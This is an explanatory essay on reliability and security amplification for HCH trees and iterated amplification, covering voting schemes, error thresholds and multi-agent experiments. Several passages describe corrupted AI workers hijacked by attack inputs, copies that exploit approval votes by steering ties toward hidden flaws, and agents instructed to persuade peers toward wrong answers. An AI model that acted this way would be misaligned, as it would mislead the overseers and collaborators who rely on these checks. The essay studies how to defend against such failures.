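# Reliability and security amplification: keeping an HCH tree safe when some workers fail or are hijacked

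## HCH trees and the two ways a worker can fail

HCH is a thought experiment about how a person would answer a hard question with as much help as they liked from copies of themselves. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described it in 2016. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. The person can therefore consult a copy, who can consult further copies, and so on. These consultations form a tree with the original question at the root. Each node of this HCH tree is a worker, which is either a person or a model imitating one. A worker sees a small question, may ask subquestions and returns an answer.

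Christiano proposed HCH as a precise way to specify a person's considered judgement, and acknowledged at the time that it had many problems. One is that some workers will fail. A tree may contain thousands of workers, and every answer higher up depends on the answers from the workers below.

### One question, two levels

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches how workers might split up the question of which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. The worker at the root asks three subquestions: which design is more useful, which costs less in total, and what risks each one carries. The worker who receives the cost question asks about construction costs, maintenance costs, non-financial costs (disruption, lost space) and how to weigh spending now against spending later. The worker on construction costs looks at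 comparable projects, estimates how much this one differs from them, and sends back a figure.

The answers then pass back up the tree. The cost worker combines four replies into one judgement about cost, and the root worker uses three judgements to choose a design. The worker on construction costs never learns which design is chosen, and the root worker never looks at a comparable project. Combining the answers sometimes requires value judgements as well as facts, for example about which risks the city should accept.

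All this assumes that people can split questions usefully. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) states this assumption in two parts: a person given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it, and can do very small instances of the task unaided, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Its example is defending a computer network, which splits into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. A split that left out the interactions would miss anything that arises only from the combination.

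### Combining and distilling

Running a large tree with real people for every question would be too expensive. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for approximating the tree's answers with a single model. It alternates between two steps.

In capability amplification, a human expert splits a question into subquestions, gives them to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer. The expert and the copies together are slower than one copy but more capable. In distillation, the model then trains on the team's questions and answers until it can produce similar answers without splitting the question. The improved model replaces the old copies and the loop starts again. At first the model answers at random, so the expert does all the work and the model learns only the simplest answers. Those answers let the expert handle slightly harder questions, which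 the model then learns from.

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five toy problems. In one, the task is to find where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items is repeated *k* times. The question for twenty shuffles can be split into where the item lands after ten, and then where an item starting from that place lands after ten more. The loop learned all five problems, at worst modestly more slowly than training on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked answers. But a hand-written algorithm did the splitting, so the experiments give no evidence on whether people can split messy real questions.

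In the shuffling results, the team was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than its model was on questions one level shallower, because answering a deeper question takes several correct replies at once. The distilled model was always less accurate than the team it imitated. Both steps of the loop therefore lost accuracy, though the losses stayed small on these problems.

Imitation was never meant to ensure safety by itself. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains that distillation would also involve rewarding the new model for behaviour its overseers approve of, questioning it about its reasoning, and having red teams look for situations in which it misbehaves. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) dismisses the programme's algorithms as too weak to play an important part in the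 arrival of superintelligence. Even if that objection about capability is right, failing workers would remain a problem for any system that builds an answer out of many small calls.

### Benign and corrigible behaviour

A worker's behaviour on a given input is benign if the worker is not trying to cause harm. This definition does not require competence, so a benign worker may misjudge the cost of a tunnel by a factor of two.

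Corrigible behaviour is more demanding. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control. Inside a tree, a corrigible worker is honest and cooperative towards the person being served, and helps the group notice and correct mistakes. For example, a corrigible worker who can't find a comparable transit project says so instead of making up a number.

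Christiano first framed the repair of failing trees in terms of benign behaviour, but wrote in 2017 that he should have argued for corrigibility instead. If every worker passes down a slightly distorted idea of what the questioner wants, the distortions could add up to something harmful after many levels, even though no one could identify a worker that failed. Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility is that a corrigible worker with only a rough idea of the questioner's wishes still knows that the questioner would want that idea improved. The worker therefore keeps checking, and small errors tend to shrink. Only an error large enough to stop the checking does lasting damage, and such errors are separate events that one can count.

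The argument is informal, and Christiano says it is not quite right yet. According to the *FAQ*, he accepts that corrigibility might not be robust, in which case he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda. Corrigibility also doesn't remove the need for repairs. *Corrigibility* grants that a system which has to learn corrigible reasoning can fail at it, as with any other learned skill, and a worker that has stopped being corrigible has no reason to welcome correction. The arithmetic below therefore depends on an idealisation, because it treats failures as countable events.

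### What size does to a small failure rate

Suppose a tree has *N* workers, each of whom fails with probability ε, independently of the others, and suppose that one failure anywhere ruins the final answer. A single worker gets through without failing with probability 1 − ε, and all of them do so with probability (1 − ε)^N. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^N.

When *N*ε is well below 1, the tree's failure rate is approximately *N*ε, so doubling the tree's size roughly doubles the risk. For example, a tree of ten workers who each fail 1% of the time has a failure rate of 9.6%.

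Now let every worker ask ten subquestions, down to four levels below the root. The tree has 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 workers. If each of them fails only once in 100,000 calls, the tree still fails about 10.5% of the time. Adding levels soon makes matters hopeless:

| Levels below the root | Workers | Chance of at least one failure (ε = 1 in 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 0.11% |
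| 3 | 1,111 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 11,111 | 10.5% |
| 5 | 111,111 | 67% |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 99.998% |

Distillation does not avoid this problem, even though only a handful of workers run at any one time. Let *s* be the probability that one copy of the current model answers without failing. An expert with ten copies succeeds with probability (1 − ε)*s*^10, and so does a model that imitates the team faithfully. Starting from *s* = 1 − ε, four rounds of the loop give (1 − ε)^11,111, the same probability as for the four-level tree.

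The assumption that one failure ruins everything exaggerates the harm from honest mistakes. A wrong maintenance estimate, for example, may well leave the choice between two transit designs unchanged. The assumption is more realistic for a misbehaving worker, which can write its answer to mislead the worker above that reads it.

In some tasks the assumption holds outright. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested a system on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is just over a million for twenty disks, and the test allowed no wrong moves. A system that errs on 1% of its steps would fail, on average, after about 100 of them. In earlier experiments cited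 in the paper, the leading reasoning models of the time mostly succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that. Voting on every move let the new system finish all of the million-plus moves.

Evidence from more ordinary work is harder to interpret. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, observed that agents' success rates fell with task length roughly as if every minute of work, measured by the time a human would need, carried the same chance of ending the attempt. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that the curve relating success to task length cannot support that conclusion either, because a mixture of tasks, each with a different constant risk, can produce the same curve. A failure rate averaged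 over many tasks therefore does not show whether an agent was unlucky or would always have failed the task.

### Random failures and attacks

That difference is decisive for an HCH tree, and Christiano uses himself as an example. If he felt an irresistible urge to do harm on one day in a million, a group of his copies would seldom have two affected members on the same day, so the others would have a good chance of containing the damage. But if some clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group, ten copies who saw it would all become saboteurs.

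The urge is a random failure. In Christiano's formal version, a worker follows a policy, which is a rule for responding to inputs. With probability 1 − ε the policy is benign on every input, and with probability ε it is adversarial. Which policy the worker gets does not depend on the input or on what happens to other workers.

The clever argument is an attack, meaning an input that makes a worker misbehave with high probability. The worker is benign except on some set of bad inputs, where every copy is likely to misbehave. The chance of failure therefore depends on which inputs arrive.

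Both kinds of failure can produce the same average rate, such as one failure in 100,000 calls. If a worker's failures are random, two copies given the same question will both fail once in ten billion times. If instead one question in 100,000 hijacks every copy that reads it, both will fail once in 100,000 times, and a thousand copies would all fail just as often.

Repeated runs can therefore distinguish the two, and Zhao applies the same reasoning to AI agents. If all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success, two independent runs would both succeed with a probability equal to the square of the single-run rate. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, that probability would equal the single-run rate. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who studied sets of repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. They found that the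 runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets, where independence would predict about 60%. No attacks were involved, since an honest agent can fail every time at a task that is too hard for it. But the figure suggests that multiplying failure rates together as if repeated runs were independent underestimates the chance that every run fails.

Honest mistakes can be purely random because a language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same input can get a good answer on one call and a bad one on the next. It is much less clear why a worker would turn malicious for reasons unrelated to what it has just read. It seems more likely that something in the input triggers most misbehaviour. If so, attacks are the larger part of the problem.

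The rarity of bad inputs offers little protection, because the inputs to a tree are not random draws. An adversary can search for a bad input and plant it in the question or in a document that some worker will read. Even without an adversary, a system that optimises hard for a person's approval may arrive at a bad input, since whatever fools the person also scores well. A model that imitates people closely will also tend to inherit their vulnerability to threats, trickery and confusing interfaces. For these reasons, Christiano prefers to measure security by how hard it is to find a bad input rather than by how common such inputs are.

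He called the two repair problems reliability amplification and security amplification. Reliability amplification means combining workers into a system that fails by chance less often than a single worker does, and the natural way to do this is some form of voting. Security amplification means combining workers into a system for which an attack is harder to find than for a single worker. His main proposal for security amplification was meta-execution, in which workers handle pointers to pieces of the input and no worker sees all of it.

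Redundancy might be enough if every worker were benign on every input, apart from occasional bad luck, but nobody knows how to establish that about a person, let alone about a model trained to imitate one. The weaker assumption that workers are benign on most inputs, with some unknown exceptions, is much easier to believe. Because the exceptions are unknown, a designer cannot filter out the bad inputs in advance, and can only arrange the workers so that a bad input is unlikely to reach them or does little harm when it does. The question for voting, splitting and rephrasing is how far they can reduce the failure rate of a whole tree on the weaker assumption alone.

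## Majority voting when failures are independent

The simplest form of reliability amplification is to put the same question to three copies of a worker and keep the answer that at least two of them give. Suppose the question has two possible answers, and each copy gets it wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways with probability ε²(1 − ε) each, or if all three err, which has probability ε³. The vote's failure rate is therefore

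3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

A team of workers who each err 1% of the time thus errs about 0.03% of the time. The formula counts every failure as a vote for the wrong answer, so it applies to malicious workers as well as careless ones, provided that failures are independent and a corrupted worker can do nothing worse than vote wrongly.

Voting helps reliable workers most. A vote among three copies divides a small failure rate ε by about 1/(3ε), which is a factor of 33 at 1% and 33,000 at one in 100,000. Voting has no effect at an error rate of 50% and increases errors above that. Adding more voters reduces failures further. With five copies and a 1% error rate, the majority is wrong only about once in 100,000 questions. Sun (2025) proves in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* that a vote among 2*n* + 1 copies has a failure rate of at most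 (4ε(1 − ε))^n. At ε = 1%, each extra pair of voters cuts this bound by a factor of 25.

Voting in stages is less reliable than a single vote with the same number of voters. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) compares one nine-way vote with three groups of three whose verdicts go to a second vote. At a 1% error rate, its formulas give about one failure in 80 million for the single vote and one in 4 million for the staged one. The staged vote can fail with only four wrong votes, two in each of two groups, while the single vote fails only if at least five are wrong. The difference disappears if the second stage adds up the groups' vote counts instead of voting on their verdicts.

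When workers are unequal, a majority vote can also be less reliable than the best worker alone. If one worker errs 0.1% of the time and two others each err 5% of the time, the majority errs about 0.26% of the time. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) tested voting among three language-model agents of unequal strength. On the inputs where agents failed, it attributed the system's failures mainly to the two weaker agents outvoting the strongest.

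### When the voter can fail too

So far we have assumed that the votes are counted correctly. But in a tree made up only of workers, a worker has to compare the three answers, and that worker can fail too. John von Neumann analysed this problem in 1952 for circuits built from unreliable components. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024), he wanted to understand how biological systems process information robustly.

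Let η be the probability that each of the three incoming answers is wrong, and ε the probability that the voter reports the opposite of the majority. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Adding the two probabilities gives

η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Three such votes, each with its own inputs, can feed a further vote, and so on. If voters fail 1% of the time and initial answers are wrong 20% of the time, the error rate falls to 11%, then 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.07%, and settles at 1.03%. More rounds of voting cannot push it below 1%, because the last voter alone fails that often.

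The error rate holds steady when η′ = η. Subtracting η and factorising gives

η′ − η = (1 − 2η)[(1 − 2ε)(η² − η) + ε].

One solution is η = 1/2, where the answer is no better than a coin toss. Voting can keep errors down only if the expression in square brackets has another root below 1/2. That expression is a quadratic in η with discriminant (1 − 2ε)(1 − 6ε). For ε below 1/2, the discriminant is positive only when ε is less than 1/6, which is von Neumann's threshold for the three-way vote. Above this threshold, the voters add errors faster than the votes remove them, and each further round brings the answer closer to a coin toss.

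| Voter's failure rate (ε) | Error rate at which repeated voting settles |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 1/6 or more | 50% |

Majority voting among more copies can work even when each copy fails more often. By Sun's generalisation, the threshold is about 23% for a five-way vote and approaches 50% as the number of copies grows.

Workers who check one another can stop errors from accumulating over many levels, but the final answer cannot be more reliable than the last worker to handle it. For an HCH tree, this floor matters more than the threshold. Reliability amplification therefore requires something more reliable than a worker to make the last comparison, such as a few lines of ordinary code or the person who asked the question.

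The threshold of 1/6 also assumes that nothing happens between votes. In a working circuit, other components compute between votes, and they fail too. Tan and colleagues report that von Neumann's full construction tolerated a failure rate of only 0.73%. Hajek and Weller later raised this to 1/6 with a better choice of components. Their result applies to formulas, which *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) defines as circuits whose components form a tree with the output at the root. An HCH tree has the same shape. For formulas with three-input components, 1/6 is the exact limit for any method of error correction. Unger proved that the limit for two-input components is about 8.9%.

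These theorems concern components that output a single bit. A worker who returns a number or a paragraph can be wrong in many ways, which can help because independent mistakes then tend to differ. Tan and colleagues show that with *q* possible answers and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, a large enough vote can tolerate any failure rate below (*q* − 1)/*q*, or 90% with ten possible answers. Real mistakes are unlikely to spread so evenly, and an adversary who chooses where the faults occur can make them agree.

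### Reliability costs depth

Error correction takes up levels of the circuit, and Evans and Schulman proved that some of this cost is unavoidable. Suppose the correct output depends on *n* inputs and each component reads at most *k* others. Without noise, a circuit needs at least log *n* / log *k* levels, because *d* levels can reach only *k*^*d* inputs. If each component flips its output with probability ε, a highly reliable circuit needs at least about

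log *n* / log(*k*(1 − 2ε)²)

levels. The reason is that a noisy component passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about any one input. Information therefore shrinks with every level it crosses, and the circuit can make up the loss only by carrying it along more paths.

With three inputs per component, a 1% failure rate increases the minimum depth by about 4%, and a 10% failure rate increases it by about 68%. At around 21%, the number of paths grows too slowly to offset the loss, and no design can compute reliably on many inputs. Von Neumann's construction is deeper than a noiseless circuit by a constant factor, so Sun describes it as optimal in a weak sense. Components that read more inputs need less extra depth. Likewise, a worker in a tree who reads three replies to every subquestion can compare them without an additional level of voters, but has more to read.

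### What redundancy costs in a tree

The number of extra workers needed depends on what the copies of a worker share. The earlier four-level tree of 11,111 workers fails about 10.5% of the time when each worker fails once in 100,000 calls.

Suppose first that three copies answer every question, split it in the same way, and share the answers that come back. Each copy should read all three replies to each subquestion and take the majority itself. A failed copy then spoils only its own answer, which the next level outvotes. If a single voter between the levels took the majority instead, its failure would mislead all three copies above, and with 11,111 such voters the tree would again fail 10.5% of the time. Using three copies takes 33,333 workers, three times as many as before, and the factor stays at three however deep the tree is. The chance that two copies fail on the same question is about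 three in 10 billion, which adds up to about one in 300,000 over 11,111 questions. The worker who compares the final three answers adds another one in 100,000 chance of failure.

Even so, three copies are not enough for arbitrarily large trees, because the risk still grows with the number of questions. A tree with eight levels below the root would have 111 million questions, and the risk would be back to about 3%. Five copies would reduce it to roughly one in a million. In general, the number of copies has to grow with the logarithm of the tree's size, and von Neumann's estimate of the overhead for circuits grows the same way.

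If each copy splits the question in its own way, the subquestions differ and the copies cannot share replies. Each of the three copies at the root then asks ten questions of its own, three copies answer each of those, and so on. The work triples at every level, and the four-level tree needs about 2.5 million workers, roughly 75 times as many as with sharing. In exchange, no single bad split can mislead all three copies, and their errors remain independent. A copy's answer is then wrong if the copy fails or if any of its ten votes does, so that approximately

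η′ = ε + 30η².

This settles at a value close to ε, at any depth, as long as ε is below 1/120. Three copies are therefore enough for a tree of any size, but the workers must fail much less often than von Neumann's threshold of 1/6. If they failed 1% of the time, errors would build up until a sufficiently deep tree became unreliable.

### A million steps without an error

Voting has had its most impressive success in a chain of steps instead of a tree. MAKER, a system by Meyerson and colleagues, solved the Towers of Hanoi with twenty disks, using a separate model call for each move. Each call gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which are passed to the next call. Each call includes none of the earlier reasoning, so a long history cannot confuse the model.

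For each move, a program keeps sampling replies until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose a reply is correct with probability *p*, and in the worst case all incorrect replies agree. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer *k* votes ahead. Swapping every vote in it gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* votes ahead, and the swapped sequence is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times as likely. Since this ratio is the same for every such sequence, the correct answer wins with probability

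1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the lead rule goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves and takes 3.06 calls per move on average. A fixed three-way vote takes three calls and goes wrong about once in 3,400 moves. The lead rule does better because it requests extra votes only when replies disagree.

Raising the formula to the power of 1,048,575, the number of moves, gives the whole run a success rate of about 34% for *k* = 3 and 99% for *k* = 4. With *k* = 2, the run would contain about 107 errors on average and practically never succeed. At this value of *p*, each extra vote of lead allows about 99 times as many steps at the same risk. The required *k* therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, and the expected number of calls grows as *s* log *s*.

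These costs assume a vote after every move. If each call produced a longer sequence of moves, two samples would seldom match exactly, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. At *p* = 0.99, assigning 1,000 moves to each call would make the run more than 10,000 times as expensive. Voting on complete attempts at a task has also helped little in practice. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote over three full runs of a multi-step agent improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action often led the agent to the same wrong answer.

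Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues estimated several models' error rates on single moves and what the run would cost with each. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and calculated that *k* = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. Its error rate on replies of normal length was on the order of one in 1,000. At that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of about 99.9%. The system made every move correctly. Most moves needed only the first three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially as more votes were taken.

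The program also discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens (word fragments) or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they increased the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every move, there should have been at most one or two such moves. There were many more without the length limit, especially when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of them.

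Move 10,241 came much closer to failure, needing 18 votes. Voting that ends on the 18th vote with a lead of three must include at least eight wrong votes, so the model was wrong about half the time on this move. In the published samples, two incorrect answers mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk and proposed the same illegal move. But they wrote down the resulting position differently, so the program counted them as separate candidates. If they had matched, the correct answer would not yet have had its lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues found no apparent reason why a few moves were so much harder than the rest.

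This result depended heavily on the setting. The prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the model only had to carry it out. Each position had exactly one correct next move, so a program could compare replies character by character, and unlike von Neumann's voters, this program never failed. No adversary chose the positions. The experiment is strong evidence that voting controls random errors over very long computations, but it did not test whether a system can decide how to split a problem.

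A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to an HCH tree. Model calls proposed ways of splitting a multiplication into two simpler problems, and other calls voted on the proposals. The system then solved both parts recursively and voted on how to combine them. All later calls worked from the winning split, so the number of calls per question did not multiply from level to level. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. The voters in this experiment were models that could themselves fail.

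### Hard steps and the price of checking

The formula requires *p* to be above one half on every step, and a high average does not guarantee this. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time on some step and its wrong answers agree, voting to a lead of three reduces the chance of success on that step to 23%. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of *n* pieces swap places on a line in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They gave o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, the optimal strategy and applied MAKER's rule with a lead of three. It solved 76% of the puzzles with *n* = 11, 16% with *n* = 12 and none with *n* = 13, which takes only 195 moves.

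Most moves had almost no errors, but the model got a few wrong more than half the time, typically because it dropped a piece from a long row of identical ones. More votes cannot correct an error that most copies share. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a similar system from 2026, assumes that separate calls err independently because they use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, but different seeds vary the reply without making the question any easier.

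Pushkin and Abbé recovered many of the lost puzzles by having the model predict eight moves at a time when simple votes disagreed. The model started from both the current position and the one before it, and the system then voted on what these predictions implied for the current move. This raised the success rate for *n* = 13 from zero to 76%, using nearly five times as many tokens. The model could often get a hard move right when it started from an earlier position, which suggests that splitting the task so finely had removed useful context as well as distractions.

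The logarithmic factor in voting is hard to avoid, even when the majority is right on every step. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) constructed a family of tasks in which later steps never reveal an earlier error. They proved that, for these tasks, any method that only samples replies at the current step, without any signal about correctness, needs at least on the order of *s* log *s* calls for *s* steps. The number of calls MAKER makes therefore grows as slowly as this kind of method allows. A perfect checker removes the logarithm, because the system can retry each step until the checker accepts the reply, which takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts on average.

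In their experiments, GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than MAKER used, erred on about 4.9% of steps in chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, and completed 51 of 100 chains unaided. When a program checked the result after every four steps and sent the model back if it was wrong, only one chain in 100 failed, and each chain took the equivalent of about 25 model calls in total. By MAKER's formula, voting until one answer led by two votes would take about 35 calls and fail on 4% of chains. That estimate assumes the same error rate at every step, but the rate varied sharply from one step to another, as it had in Checkers Jumping.

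Checking works so well here because a program can recognise a correct result. Few questions in an HCH tree have answers that a program can check. For example, nobody has a program that can tell whether a worker has correctly estimated a transit line's maintenance costs, and two sound estimates will seldom match exactly.

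## Reliability amplification: voting when many answers are acceptable

A program that counts matching answers may find no majority when sound answers differ, as estimates of a transit line's maintenance costs do. In 2016 Christiano proposed a form of reliability amplification for such questions, in which workers talk to one another and then vote on which answers are acceptable. It works only if a benign worker can tell a good answer from a harmful one, even when the worker would have answered differently.

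### Defining reliability amplification

Christiano's definition concerns whole policies. The workers in a system come from some probability distribution over policies. That distribution is ε-close to benign if its total variation distance from some distribution of benign policies is at most ε. The total variation distance between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. For a finite list of policies *x*, it equals

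½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|.

For example, suppose a process produces a careful worker 60% of the time, a hasty but well-meaning one 39% of the time and a saboteur 1% of the time. A benign process could produce the first two 60% and 40% of the time. The distance between the processes is ½(0 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, so the first process is 0.01-close to benign.

This is equivalent to the mixture described earlier, in which a biased coin toss decides whether a worker's policy is benign. The definition doesn't specify the other policy, and Christiano treats it as adversarial, the worst case.

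Reliability amplification is the problem of using a distribution that is ε-close to benign to build a system that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. The builder may use any number of copies and any other resources, provided the system responds within some time limit, such as a day. Without the requirement of similar capability, the problem would be trivial, because a system that refuses every question harms nobody. The definition also excludes attacks, since a benign policy must be benign on every input.

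### The approval vote

For a single decision, the scheme draws three copies independently and lets them talk for a while. Each copy then proposes an action. Once all three proposals are in, each copy approves as many of them as it likes. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

If all three copies are benign, any outcome of the vote is acceptable. If two or three are corrupted, the scheme offers no protection, but this happens with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, the failure rate of a plain three-way vote. The hard case is a team with exactly one corrupted copy, which occurs with probability 3ε(1 − ε)², or about 3ε. If such a team chose at random, it would pick the harmful proposal a third of the time, so the overall failure rate would be about ε, no better than a single worker's.

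Let *q* be the probability that the harmful proposal wins in a team with one corrupted copy. The team's failure rate is then

3*q*ε(1 − ε)² + 3ε² − 2ε³,

which is close to 3*q*ε when ε is very small and *q* is not. The vote therefore helps only if *q* is below one third. In principle any fixed advantage over chance is enough, because three teams can hold a vote in the same way as three workers, and so on. If *q* stays the same, each round multiplies a small failure rate by about 3*q* and triples the number of copies.

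| Chance that one corrupted copy prevails (*q*) | Team's failure rate when each copy fails 1% of the time | Copies needed to cut a one-in-a-million failure rate a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 9 |
| 10% | 0.32% | 729 |
| 30% | 0.91% | about 3 × 10³¹ |
| 33.3% | 1.01% | no number is enough |

A slight advantage is therefore useless in practice. How good the benign copies' judgement has to be depends on how they vote. Suppose they always approve good proposals, and each of them independently approves the harmful one with probability *m*. The corrupted copy approves only its own proposal. If neither benign copy makes a mistake, the harmful proposal has one approval, the other two have two each, and it loses. One mistake produces a three-way tie, and two mistakes let the harmful proposal win outright. Hence

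*q* = ⅔*m*(1 − *m*) + *m*².

At *m* = 10%, *q* is 7% and the vote cuts a small failure rate almost fivefold. At *m* = 41%, *q* reaches one third. The benign copies must therefore reject harmful proposals at least 59% of the time for the vote to beat a random choice. Rejecting half of them would make the vote worse than a random choice, because the corrupted copy also has a vote. If whatever fools one benign copy always fools the other, *q* equals *m*.

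Language-model researchers use votes of nearly this form. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) and *MALLM* (2025), a framework for running groups of models, both include an approval vote, in which each agent sees three final answers and lists the ones it approves, and a cumulative vote, in which each agent divides ten points among the answers. Approval voting is safer when one agent is corrupted. Suppose two benign agents recognise both good answers and give each of them five points, while the corrupted agent gives all ten points to its own harmful answer. All three answers then tie at ten points, and a random choice picks the harmful one a third of the time. Under approval voting, each good answer would get two votes and the harmful one would get one.

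Christiano added his own version to *alba*, a program that specifies a candidate scheme for training an aligned system. The program applies the vote just before it builds the HCH tree. It runs on stand-ins for AI capabilities, so it defines the procedure precisely but doesn't test whether benign workers can recognise good proposals. According to its documentation, "a number of deal-breaking problems" would leave a powerful system built this way unaligned.

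### Why counting answers is not enough

Ordinary redundancy relies on every correct computation producing the same result. Christiano's counterexample is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each worker picks one of the 100 at random. Three copies will give three different answers 97% of the time. Asking more copies doesn't help, because in a million replies each answer will appear about 10,000 times and nothing will distinguish the bad one. If the copies with good answers have no way to agree, the failure rate cannot fall below 1%.

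Approval voting can solve this problem because judging an answer can be easier than producing it. A worker who based a maintenance estimate on one city's trams can check whether a colleague's comparison with another city is fair. But the worker must be willing to approve unfamiliar answers. If each benign copy approves only its own proposal, all three proposals tie with one approval each, and the team must again choose at random.

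For some harmful answers, judging is no easier than answering. A contract might contain a clause that does damage only years later, and a worker might need to understand the contract as well as its drafter to spot the clause. The discussion before the vote is supposed to help, since the copies can ask one another for reasons, but a corrupted copy can give misleading ones.

### Keeping a plan when its author fails

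Many tasks require a series of actions that make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three copies each design a tram route, and the first decision is where to buy land for a depot. Each copy proposes a site that suits its own route. Once a site wins the vote, only the copy that proposed it knows the rest of the plan.

This can undo the benefit of voting. A corrupted copy can propose a good depot, which benign copies have no reason to reject. If its proposal wins a third of the time, the team commits to a corrupted planner with a probability of about 3ε × ⅓ = ε, the same as if it had used one worker from the start. Later votes offer little protection if the other copies can't judge or replace the next step.

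Christiano's remedy is for the copies to agree on a shared version of whatever private thoughts guide the plan. In the tram example, they would agree on a route, the reasons for it and the next few decisions before buying any land, so that any benign copy could continue the plan. It would also be enough for each pair of copies to share a plan, if the third copy could settle a later dispute between them. MAKER avoided this problem because every call received the same strategy.

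Some plans may be hard to share. The discussion of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) raises the worry that a scientist with only a week to work might spend all of it absorbing earlier research, then hand over to a successor in the same position. Christiano answered that people can divide and pass on anything they can formalise, and that intuition mainly helps them reach the same conclusions faster. He also called it an open question whether a large group could hold a complex state of knowledge in this way. Voting requires more, because the other copies must understand the plan well enough to notice when someone departs from it.

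### When one copy is much cleverer

So far *q* has been a fixed number, but it depends on the copies' relative abilities. Christiano gives the extreme case of two friendly humans deliberating with a malicious superintelligence. The humans have two of the three votes, but the superintelligence can probably persuade them to approve whatever it wants. Yudkowsky similarly writes that any system trained to win approval from people much less intelligent than itself would by default learn to exploit their weaknesses, because people "are not secure systems".

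Two studies of language models include this kind of persuasion in their experiments. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one agent makes the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers in random order. The researchers secretly instruct some of the peers to choose a wrong answer and write a plausible argument for it. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) compares agents that work separately with agents that exchange messages. When agents exchange messages, a minority can persuade the others and become the majority.

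The second study counters this by weighting each agent's answer by a credibility score, which changes after each question based on how a judge rates the agent's contribution. In one example with two faithful agents, the group's final answer was wrong, but the judge identified an adversarial agent's influence in the message history and did not penalise the faithful agents. Such scores can expose an agent that repeatedly misleads the group. They help less against a worker that has behaved well until now or is corrupted only for the current question, and the judge can also fail.

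A cleverer corrupted copy can do damage even when the benign copies reject every harmful proposal. If both benign copies approve both good-looking proposals, the proposals tie at two approvals each, and the corrupted copy can choose the winner by approving one of them. Suppose each benign proposal has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that only the corrupted copy can see. A random choice between them is flawed 5% of the time. The corrupted copy can pick a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which is 9.75% of the time.

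If 1% of workers are corrupted, about 3% of teams have one corrupted copy, so this adds around 0.14 percentage points to the failure rate. That is almost five times the 0.03% chance that a team has two. The added failure rate is also proportional to ε, so the total is no longer of order ε², even though no harmful proposal ever wins.

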